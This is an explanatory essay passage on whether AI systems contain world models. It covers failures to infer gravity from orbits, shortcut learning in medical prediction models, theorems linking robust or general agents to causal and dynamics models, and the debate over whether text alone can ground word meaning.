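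In 2025, researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of planets in five simulated solar systems. For each orbit, the models received 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict its strength at the rest. The prompt placed the sun at the origin but labelled the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor.

The problem is easy for anyone who suspects that it involves gravity. In the researchers' sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) at one step, with an outcome of 0.00002908. Multiplying this outcome by the squared distance from the sun, 728.3, gives 0.0212. The same calculation at another step also gives 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at a step with a missing outcome gives that outcome.

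Models like these can recite Newton's law, so they probably failed mainly because they didn't recognise that it applied, as with the car wash question. But the experiment was small, and all three models date from 2025, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

Larger specialised models don't seem to avoid the problem entirely. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested models claimed to forecast many kinds of physical system, and found that how well they generalise depends heavily on their training data, size and design.

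### Does failed retraining show ignorance?

Retraining changes a network and may not draw on what the network already has. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a network on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, and a recognisable world map emerged in its internal activity. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After retraining on distances, the network could use the new cities only in questions about distance. After retraining on angles, it got much better at using them in all the tasks. The network started with the same map both times, so a failure to build on a map doesn't show that the network lacks one.

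Judging by their reasoning, Vafa and colleagues might answer that people use these models by adapting them to new tasks, and that a map that plays no part after the adaptation is of little help, even if a probe can find it. This seems right about usefulness, but it means that their probe tests a network together with a retraining method.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation for the failure with planets. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. It had learned their order only roughly, which would make distances hard to compute, let alone forces.

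Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain numbers, adding noise to keep small errors from building up. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. The first kind of network resembles Kepler's approach and the second Newton's, and the Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions.

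So a network that fails a test for Newton's model may have a different but coherent one. But Liu and colleagues' setting was easier, because every star had the same mass and stayed in one place. They also didn't alter the encoded force or ellipse to check whether the networks used it.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the separate symbols and added physical knowledge in other ways. Training a network to also report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut its mean squared error in forecasting positions from 1.08 to 0.14. In a separate test of force direction, where 1 is perfect, the best of nine versions averaged 0.54 and the plain network 0.34. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without retraining, these scores fell to 0.41 and 0.27, although the true force still pointed toward the star.

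### Rules without marked limits

Even a coherent model applies only under certain conditions. Kepler's ellipses describe a planet's path only while one star dominates its motion. If a second star passed close by, a network that had learned to continue ellipses would presumably keep predicting ellipses, while one that computed forces could at least in principle add the new star's pull.

A set of separate rules is harder to trust than one coherent model, because each rule has its own limits and nothing marks them. A language model might use two separate rules to give the correct boiling points of water in Denver and La Paz, but have no rule for a hut at an altitude nobody writes about.

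Ordinary accuracy scores do little to reveal this problem. The conditions in which the taxi network did worst made up one in a thousand of the states in ordinary rides, so it could fail in all of them and still score 99.9%. The directions it produces may not reveal the problem either. In about a quarter of the illegal moves that Beckmann and colleagues studied, the network in effect represented the taxi as being at a different intersection, where the turn might well have been legal. The signal for the taxi's true position was weaker than usual in these cases, so someone monitoring the network's internal activity might have noticed that it was losing track of the taxi's position.

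## What it takes to succeed when the situation changes

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the rest. One model produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his colleagues explained the rule. The hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

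The rule described the records correctly. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, 20% would die if sent home, and 10% of other patients die. The records would show asthma patients at half the risk of other patients, but a hospital that sent them home because of this would quadruple their risk. The prediction held only while doctors treated asthma patients as emergencies, and a hospital that acted on it would have stopped doing so.

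The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. It had presumably picked up the same pattern, and they could not tell what else it had learned.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

The asthma rule is a shortcut, and networks that read medical images learn shortcuts too. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to test how well networks performed on images from a system they hadn't trained on. The networks often did worse on those images. They could also identify, almost without error, which hospital system an image came from.

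Recognising the hospital helps a program predict pneumonia if the disease is much more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose 300 of 1,000 X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, but only 10 of 1,000 from hospital B do. A program could ignore the lungs and rate every image from A as riskier than every image from B. The usual measure of performance is the *AUC*, the chance that a random image with the disease gets a higher rating than a random one without it. This program scores 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Within either hospital, or at a third one, it is no better than guessing.

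Suppose a second program looks only at the lungs and scores 0.78 everywhere. Nobody could choose between the two programs by their scores on the pooled images. Training rewards right answers on the training data, so it also gives no reason to prefer one of two methods that are equally good at producing them. The method a network learns can depend on accidents such as its random starting weights. In 2020, a Google team led by Alexander D'Amour trained networks that differed only in such accidents. The networks scored about the same on ordinary test images of the eye, but their scores varied much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

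Shortcuts in hospital records can be harder to spot than in pictures. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes a hypothetical early-warning system that predicts which patients will deteriorate, partly from how often staff order laboratory tests. Worried doctors presumably order more tests, so the cue works until the system moves to a hospital with different testing habits. Epic, an American medical-record software company, sells a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and this model may be a real example. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that it had an AUC of only 0.63 in an outside evaluation, far below its advertised performance.

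A model can also fail without being moved to a new site. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from roughly the first year of the pandemic, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year later. *Harnessing artificial intelligence in sepsis care* describes a sepsis system at the University of Michigan that the hospital suspended in 2020 because it produced too many alerts when the pandemic changed the mix of patients. *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs* cites a 2023 study in which a model's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, fell by up to 33% in younger patients, probably because the training data contained too few of them.

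Medical language models have similar trouble. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) warns that when developers adapt these models to new populations, specialties or care settings, the models can make "contextual errors," in which the output looks plausible but overlooks something essential about the patient or the circumstances. It argues for models that adjust their reasoning to the setting as they answer, without retraining, but does not test them. For models that forecast a patient's future, *Why Zero-Shot Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (Bedi, Fries and Shah) recommends checking whether the forecasts rely on administrative cues such as discharge codes.

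### The good regulator theorem

Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy. Several researchers have tried to settle by proof whether any system that copes with change must contain a model of its world.

The best-known attempt is a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. According to its title, any good regulator has to be a model of the system it regulates. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does. The paper's theorem is much weaker than its title, though people often cite the title as if it were the theorem. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the theorem establishes only that at least one optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way.

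That response can be trivial. In the mountain hut, leaving the burner on full brings the water to 90 °C, whatever its starting temperature, and holds it there until the pot boils dry. The burner regulates the temperature very well, but it does the same thing in every state and contains no model of water or air pressure. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

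A newer version, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), covers machines whose internal state changes with what they sense. If such a machine keeps its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can always attribute beliefs to it. The observer pairs each internal state with the environment states that can occur alongside it, and these "beliefs" update in a way that resembles Bayesian reasoning. But the theorem shows only that the machine can be interpreted this way, and the attributed beliefs can be trivial. For the burner on full, the belief would be only that the water has some temperature.

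### Handling every known shift takes a causal model

Richens and Everitt proved a result much closer to what people had taken Conant and Ashby to have shown. It concerns causal models. A *causal model* has a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and a probability for each variable given its direct causes:

*P*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = ∏ᵢ *P*(*v*ᵢ | pa*ᵢ*)

Here pa*ᵢ* stands for the values of the direct causes of *v*ᵢ. To predict what happens if somebody forces a variable to take a value, written do(*X* = *x*), one drops only that variable's own factor from the product. The pneumonia records gave the probability of dying given asthma, but the hospital needed the probability of dying given asthma and do(treat at home). A causal model can supply that probability, which may not be available from a table of past outcomes.

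The theorem applies to an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis. The decision must not change the facts that determine how good it is. No policy can be best in every version of the environment, since the agent could then ignore the environment. The agent must also perform well after every *local intervention*, which is a change to one variable that doesn't depend on the values of the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred.

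Under these assumptions, the decisions of an optimal agent determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for everything that influences the outcome. This holds for almost all environments, except those in which the numbers happen to cancel out exactly.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who transfers to a ward where every patient has received some treatment. The doctor has to adapt immediately, without experimenting on the patients. A simplified version shows how an observer can use the doctor's decisions alone to work out what the doctor knows.

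Suppose the treatment cures each patient with probability *p* = 0.8, which the observer doesn't know. The doctor must decide, without an examination, whether to discharge a patient or keep them in. Discharging a cured patient or keeping an ill one scores 1, and the wrong decision scores 0. Discharging scores *p* on average and keeping scores 1 − *p*, so the doctor discharges. The observer learns from this only that *p* is at least 0.5.

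The observer then describes a different ward, where something has made every patient ill. The doctor keeps the patients in. Now the observer mixes the two cases. With probability *q* the patient comes from the treated ward, and otherwise from the ward where everyone is ill. Discharging scores *qp* and keeping scores 1 − *qp*, and the two are equal when:

*q* = 1 / (2*p*)

As the observer lowers *q* from 1, the doctor's decision changes at *q* = 0.625. The observer can therefore calculate that *p* = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8, although the doctor has never mentioned a probability.

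Repeating the procedure for an untreated ward gives the recovery rate without treatment. If the rates differ, the treatment affects the illness, and the graph needs an arrow from treatment to illness. The full proof works backwards in this way from the outcome to its causes, then to their causes. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition that an agent can allow for a disturbance only if it knows how the disturbance will affect the outcome.

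Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also cover an agent whose average score falls short of the best possible by at most δ. If δ is 0.1 in the example, the doctor's decision could change anywhere from *q* = 0.56 to *q* = 0.69, and the observer would put *p* between 0.73 and 0.89. In general, the error in these estimates grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the method may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables to see how its accuracy depends on the agent's mistakes. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make good decisions after these changes.

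Records of which X-ray features occur with which diseases don't generally reveal whether the disease causes the feature or the feature causes the disease. If the training data and the learner's built-in assumptions don't settle which causes which, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every shift. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. If the pneumonia project had collected records of a million more patients with asthma, and all of them had received intensive care, the records alone still wouldn't have shown how those patients would have done at home.

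The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, but its conclusion also holds for agents that aren't told. An agent that can cope without being told could also cope if told, by ignoring the information, so it needs at least as much knowledge as an agent that is told. The theorem also requires the agent to succeed after every local intervention, which is much harder to meet. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer changes would reveal a less complete model.

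### Reaching distant goals takes a dynamics model

Unlike the doctor's decision, which leaves the patient's illness as it was, a robot's actions change what it will face next. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for such agents, except that the conditions stay the same and the agent has to achieve many different goals.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It has at least two actions to choose from, and can get from any state to any other. The chance *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state never changes. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.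 Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to goals can then estimate every *P* with an error of at most:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The estimates together form a dynamics model, since they give the probability of each next state after each action.

The proof uses bets. Suppose a kitchen robot clicks the igniter on a stove, and each click lights the burner with probability 0.7. An observer lets the robot choose between two goals for five tries: press a green button and then light the burner at most *k* times, or press a red button and then light it more than *k* times. The button it presses shows which outcome it is betting on.

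With five tries, the chance of at most three successes is 47%, so a perfect robot presses red if *k* is 3. The chance of at most four is 83%, so it presses green if *k* is 4. Switching at 4 out of 5 gives an estimate of 0.8. With 50 tries, the robot switches at 35, which gives an estimate of exactly 0.7. Each try uses two sub-goals, one for clicking the igniter and one for the required result, and the button adds one more. Five tries therefore need a depth of 11, and 50 tries need a depth of 101.

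Here is the bound for a few cases:

| True probability *P* | Shortfall δ | Depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

In the first case, the model is very crude, because the estimate for a fair coin could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. At depth 101, it is fairly good. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate at that depth reveals something about the odds.

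The last row matters most for unusual situations. An error of 0.015 is larger than the true probability of 0.01, so the estimate could be zero. An agent can meet the theorem's standard while treating a rare event as impossible. The theorem therefore guarantees little about conditions that seldom matter, the ones people tend to leave unstated.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach more distant goals. This suggests the result may hold for agents that are good only on average, at least in small environments.

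Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without its behavior revealing the value of any single probability. If one igniter works 90% of the time and another 60%, a robot that must produce a flame on the next click only has to identify the better one. It would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%. A network that takes one X-ray and gives one answer isn't pursuing a multi-step goal either, so this theorem doesn't apply to it, though the first theorem might.

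*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions partly at random, with larger errors. For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the error bound rises from 0.07 to 0.12. The proof requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that always chose between the two buttons by coin toss would get at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

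Cifuentes also covers agents that can't fully see what state they are in, and the result holds even for an agent that sees nothing. There is no time limit, so the agent can act at random until it happens to have made the required number of tries. It needs knowledge only for the first action, when it decides which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for slow progress. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state, a blind agent could succeed without knowing anything about the world.

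Achieving every goal in one environment also takes less knowledge than coping with changes to it. Imagine a kitchen robot whose barometer always shows the true air pressure. To plan its cooking, the robot needs to know only that the reading matches the pressure. If the barometer jams, the robot also needs to know that pressure moves the needle and not the reverse. Richens and colleagues prove that coping with changes requires this causal knowledge, while achieving every goal in a fixed environment doesn't.

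### Remembering which environment it is

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has to find out for itself what has changed, a case neither theorem deals with directly. The agent is in one of several environments and doesn't know which. It can store information about what it has seen and done, and it chooses each action using only this memory and its current goal.

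Suppose two environments contain the same place, such as a fork in a path, where they demand different actions. Any agent that does well reaches the fork with probability at least ρ, at time *t*₁ in one environment and *t*₂ in the other. A right action there is worth at least *g* more than any wrong one, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. If the agent's total value is within ε of the best possible in both environments, then its memories at the fork, *M*₁ and *M*₂, satisfy:

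TV(*M*₁, *M*₂) ≥ 1 − ε/(ργ^*t*₁ *g*) − ε/(ργ^*t*₂ *g*)

TV is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of memory states. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

If ρ = 1, γ = 0.9, both times equal 10, *g* = 1 and ε = 0.05, then 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.349, each fraction is 0.05/0.349, or 0.143, and the distance must be at least 0.71. Someone who saw only the agent's memory could identify the environment at least 86% of the time, if both environments were equally likely beforehand. With an ε above about 0.17, the bound would be negative, so any distance would satisfy it.

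The proof uses the fact that an agent loses more than ε if it chooses wrongly at the fork too often. To avoid this in the example, it must choose the first environment's right action at least 86% of the time in that environment and at most 14% of the time in the other. Identical memories would lead to identical choices, so its memories in the two environments must differ by at least the gap between those figures.

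A second theorem makes a stronger assumption about the memory, which is that it contains enough information to predict the value of each action for a rich set of simple test goals. Such a memory also contains enough to predict approximately what will happen next after each action.

Yamin and colleagues illustrated both results in a small gridworld. A corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and one going down, and the agent is told which end to reach. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. Nothing in the corridor reveals this, so the agent has to try an arm and see which way it moves. The researchers trained six kinds of network, eight times each, and used probes to test whether the memory of four of them distinguished normal controls from swapped ones:

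| Network | Success rate | Probe accuracy, first visit to fork | Probe accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 48% | 50% |
| Sees the last three steps | 88% | 48% | 97% |
| Running memory of positions | 75% | 48% | 97% |
| Running memory of positions and actions | 78% | 48% | 100% |
| No memory, told the controls | 100% | – | – |
| Running memory, told the controls | 78% | – | – |

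The network without memory scored below the 50% it could have achieved by always choosing the same arm, because contradictory training made it hesitate at the fork. After trying an arm, the other networks almost always recorded whether the controls were swapped. Failure to detect the swap probably doesn't explain their remaining errors, since the network with a running memory scored only 78% even when its input indicated whether the controls were swapped.

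Another network used the running memory of positions to predict the next position at the fork, with an error rate of 17%. Always guessing the most common position gave an error rate of 46%, and the network without memory did no better than that.

The gridworld illustrates the first theorem more than it tests it. The theorem's standard is the best performance possible with the right policy for each environment. On the first visit to the fork, no agent can know the controls, so none can come close enough to that standard in both environments for the theorem to apply. On later visits the memories did separate, but an agent that knew the controls from the start would have no reason to return. The result still shows why memory matters in practice, for example when a robot must infer the terrain from its own movements.

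### Which systems the theorems cover

All three theorems assume that a system succeeds and derive what that success requires. They don't show that any current system succeeds broadly enough for them to apply, and the accompanying experiments use small artificial environments. The theorems don't cover a pneumonia detector that fails at another hospital or the taxi network that failed after a few forced detours. A network can also forecast ordinary orbits well using rules of thumb without contradicting the theorems, because that task is much narrower than they assume.

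The first two theorems also concern behaviour, so they don't show how a system stores its model or whether it plans with it. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal in an enormous table would satisfy the second theorem, because an observer could extract the probabilities from the table. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a model. The editing experiments on the Othello network show that the network uses a particular representation, which the theorems can't do. An agent can also know how its world works but plan so badly that its behaviour doesn't reveal this. A probe might then find knowledge that the observer's bets wouldn't reveal.

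Richens and colleagues still see a use for the result in safety. If people could extract a model of the world from a capable agent, they could use it to check the agent's plans, even in a domain they don't understand well. The guarantee is stronger for agents that are better at reaching distant goals, and the researchers expect the most serious safety problems from those same agents. But they currently query the agent about one transition at a time, and they leave methods that could handle complex environments to future work.

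A hospital choosing a diagnostic model still needs to run a trial, even with the theorems. Confirming that a model meets their conditions would itself require testing it under a great many changes, and the hospital mainly needs to know how well the model works for its own patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a survey of 2,425 American hospitals that use predictive models, of which 61% checked accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. Rural hospitals and those serving the most deprived areas were less likely to run these checks, although their patients may well differ most from those in the training data.

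## Whether text alone can connect words to things

The theorems about agents concern systems that act in an environment and observe the results. A language model trained only on text has never done this. Its training data contain many sentences about potatoes, stoves and mountains, but not the things themselves. Even if its internal states form a coherent model, it isn't obvious what makes them represent potatoes rather than only patterns among words.

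### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this difficulty for the rule-based programs of classical AI and called it the *symbol grounding problem*. He imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines each string of unfamiliar shapes with other unfamiliar shapes. The learner can go from entry to entry forever without finding out which string stands for a horse. Other people can use the dictionary because they already know what many of the words mean.

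Not every word needs its own link to the world, since someone who can recognise a pot, a lid and steam can learn "pressure cooker" from a definition. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader must already know before definitions can supply the rest. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad proposed tying a basic vocabulary to the senses. A neural network would learn the sensory features that distinguish horses from cows, for instance, and attach a name to each category. A symbolic program could then combine those names to build the rest of the vocabulary.

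Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar case against language models:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to convey.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives form and nothing else.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. So such a system can't learn meaning, and a sensitive enough test would expose it.

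They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies with stock praise. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus can't give any useful help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller sent it a similar plea.

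The story was a poor forecast of what language models would be able to write. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In their version of the story, the octopus may never be detected. But a large model's training data include plenty of text about catapults and bears, while the octopus had only two people's chat. As Bender and Koller said, the octopus would still be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects, though it wouldn't need that ability to give good advice about coconuts.

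Most of the dispute is about the third premise. People write about the world for a purpose, so the form of their sentences contains a good deal of evidence about the world and about their purposes. A thought experiment can't easily show that this evidence is insufficient.

### Five things called grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different connections, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate:

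| Kind | What it connects | Example for "kettle" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | Actual kettles |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensations or movements | The whistle, the weight in the hand |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Boil", "lid", "tea" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Both take "the kettle" to mean the red one |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | An entry in a product database |

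They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds connect representations only to other representations. This argument also counts against Harnad's own remedy, because if a network links "kettle" to an internal image, something still has to make that image an image of kettles.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would form rich links between the word "kettle" and a kettle's whistle and weight, but it would have no more direct contact with kettles than a language model has, since both learn from records of people's lives. They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer to things. They accept that the recordings would contain far more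 information about the world than text does, but they see this as a difference of degree.

### How text might reach the world

One reply to the octopus argument is that text reflects the structure of the world because people in the world wrote it. Red is more similar to orange than to green, for example, and the way people use colour words may reflect this. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe early evidence from Abdou and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the relations among colour words inside language models partly matched the relations among colours in CIELAB, a colour scale designed to fit human vision.

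In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few colour names with their codes (the amounts of red, green and blue) and asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well. The researchers also drew small grid worlds out of text characters and showed the models which positions went with a few direction words. GPT-3 could then use related words missing from the examples, even on rotated grids, but smaller models could not. The rotated grids are probably the better evidence, because a model could have memorised colour codes from web pages.

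But structure alone can't determine what a word refers to. If everyone moved the compass labels round by a quarter turn, so that "north" meant east and "east" meant south, the relations among the four words would stay the same. Other text rules out many such alternatives by connecting north with polar bears and cold, but those words need a link to the world too. In Patel and Pavlick's test, the examples in the prompt supplied that link. Likewise, the structure of the maps and dates that probes recover from language models can't by itself determine what they refer to.

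*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that if language models do refer to things, it is because people's habits of referring left traces in language, and training turns those traces into stable numerical relations. In *Language writ large*, Harnad attributes some of the models' apparent coherence to constraints inherent in language at scale, but maintains that the models completely lack sensorimotor grounding.

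A second reply is that words can refer through the community that uses them. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to when somebody first gave it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a language model's words can refer in the same way, provided the model counts as part of the community.

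Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Some philosophers answer that the model's design can take the place of this intention, because its makers built it to continue human usage. Others say that mechanical repetition is enough. Neither answer easily explains how a model can name something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn in text characters, since there is no earlier use to inherit.

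This reply may well be right about reference, but reference of this kind requires very little. If mechanical repetition is enough, then the program that prints "100 °C" whatever anyone types also refers to a temperature, even though it gives the wrong boiling point in the mountain hut.

Piantadosi and Hill think reference matters less than people suppose (a view Millière and Buckner also discuss). They argue that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, so its meaning must come from its relations to other concepts, which text can teach. However, the philosopher Ned Block, who developed this kind of theory, required those relations to connect sensory input with behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense.

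Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument mainly on training with human feedback. They start from the idea that something can represent the world only if it can also misrepresent it. Suppose a frog's brain cell fires at flies and occasionally at bees. Firing at a bee is a mistake only if the cell has the function of detecting flies, which evolution could have given it. Training a network to predict the next word doesn't obviously give it such a function, because the only standard is whether the predicted word comes next.

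Feedback training adds another standard, truthfulness, which is one of the things people consider when they rank a model's answers. The training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained this way has the function of producing true statements, so a false statement counts as a misrepresentation. They don't claim that this means the model understands anything.

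The argument works only to the extent that the feedback is accurate. Raters can reward only what they believe or can check, and their judgements mostly concern general facts. A rater can mark down a wrong boiling point for water at 3,000 metres, but can't know that a future user will be in a hut at that altitude.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write. Millière and Buckner trace much of the disagreement to different background theories of meaning, which determine what people accept as evidence. A follower of Kripke and a follower of Bender and Koller could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a model's words mean anything.

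### What people know from their senses

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of which parts of human knowledge are hard to learn from text. It compares language models' ratings of words with human ratings from existing collections. In one collection, 829 people rated words on general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete their meanings are. In another, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body.

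Four models rated the same words as the people did, in four rounds and with nearly the same instructions. They rated about 4,400 of the words for the senses and actions. The researchers had to ask how much "human beings" experience a flower by smelling it because, when asked about its own experience, the model replied that it had no body.

For each quality, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. This table gives the number of qualities for which they found no reliable evidence of a shortfall:

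| | Training data | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

This standard is fairly lenient because one person's ratings are noisy, so a model that gives typical ratings can agree with someone better than another person does. The two text-only models still fell short of it on every sense and every action.

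GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest for qualities that people associate with vision, including touch and how easy something is to imagine. The strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many ways besides visual training, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate its effect. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images may not have been necessary for GPT-4's scores.

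Training on text alone, without any sensory input, can also improve such ratings a great deal. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of English words. They then measured how closely the model and people agreed on which words had similar ratings. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers.

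A high score on these ratings therefore shows that a model can predict what people say about their senses, which is relational knowledge in the earlier table's terms. Some of the improvement was specific to the rating task, because fine-tuning on questions and answers about sensory qualities improved the ratings much less. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, but its ratings for vision had a slightly negative correlation with people's (−0.08) before fine-tuning, so image input does not guarantee good ratings.

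Newer models can rate such qualities fairly well but don't mention them as people do. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. The models gave more word associations than people and mentioned feelings less. The best model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern at only 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. In a separate test, where the models rated 751 nouns on named qualities such as colour and emotion, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people.

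The models may have scored low in the first test because they treated a request for properties as a request for a definition, rather than because they lack a connection to the world. Still, the contrast resembles the car wash results, where a model often had the relevant information but didn't use it until somebody asked about it.

### Knowing the word but not the situation

Even if someone solved the symbol grounding problem, so that a model's "car wash" referred to car washes as securely as a person's does, the model still wouldn't know where the user's car was. The user's situation can change at any time, even though words keep largely the same meaning from one conversation to the next.

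Bender and Koller draw a related distinction between the conventional meaning of an expression and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. A photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants them to put a hand inside their coat flap. To understand this, the listener needs to know about the occasion as well as about Napoleon.

Speakers rely on *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share. In 1991, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan used "grounding" to mean adding to this common ground. This is the communicative kind of grounding in the table. People do it by checking that the other person has understood, and by repeating or rephrasing whatever wasn't clear.

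*Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) shows how much even simple instructions to a robot leave out. "Cook" may only mean switching on a microwave that already has food in it. "Cook dinner" depends on who is eating, what they like, what ingredients are available and where the pans are. To follow "put it over there", the robot has to see where the speaker is pointing.

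They also quote three people's descriptions of the same video of a kitchen task. One person mentions a yellow-handled knife, another just "the knife", and the third a knife between the lettuce and the apple. ChatGPT turned all three descriptions into short, simple commands. But a robot can't follow these commands unless it can find the knife, and rephrasing the descriptions doesn't help it do that.

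Someone who types a question to a chat assistant has much less common ground with it than with a person in the same room. For example, the user can see the car in the driveway and doesn't think to mention it. A neighbour standing there would see the car anyway, but the model receives only what the user typed.

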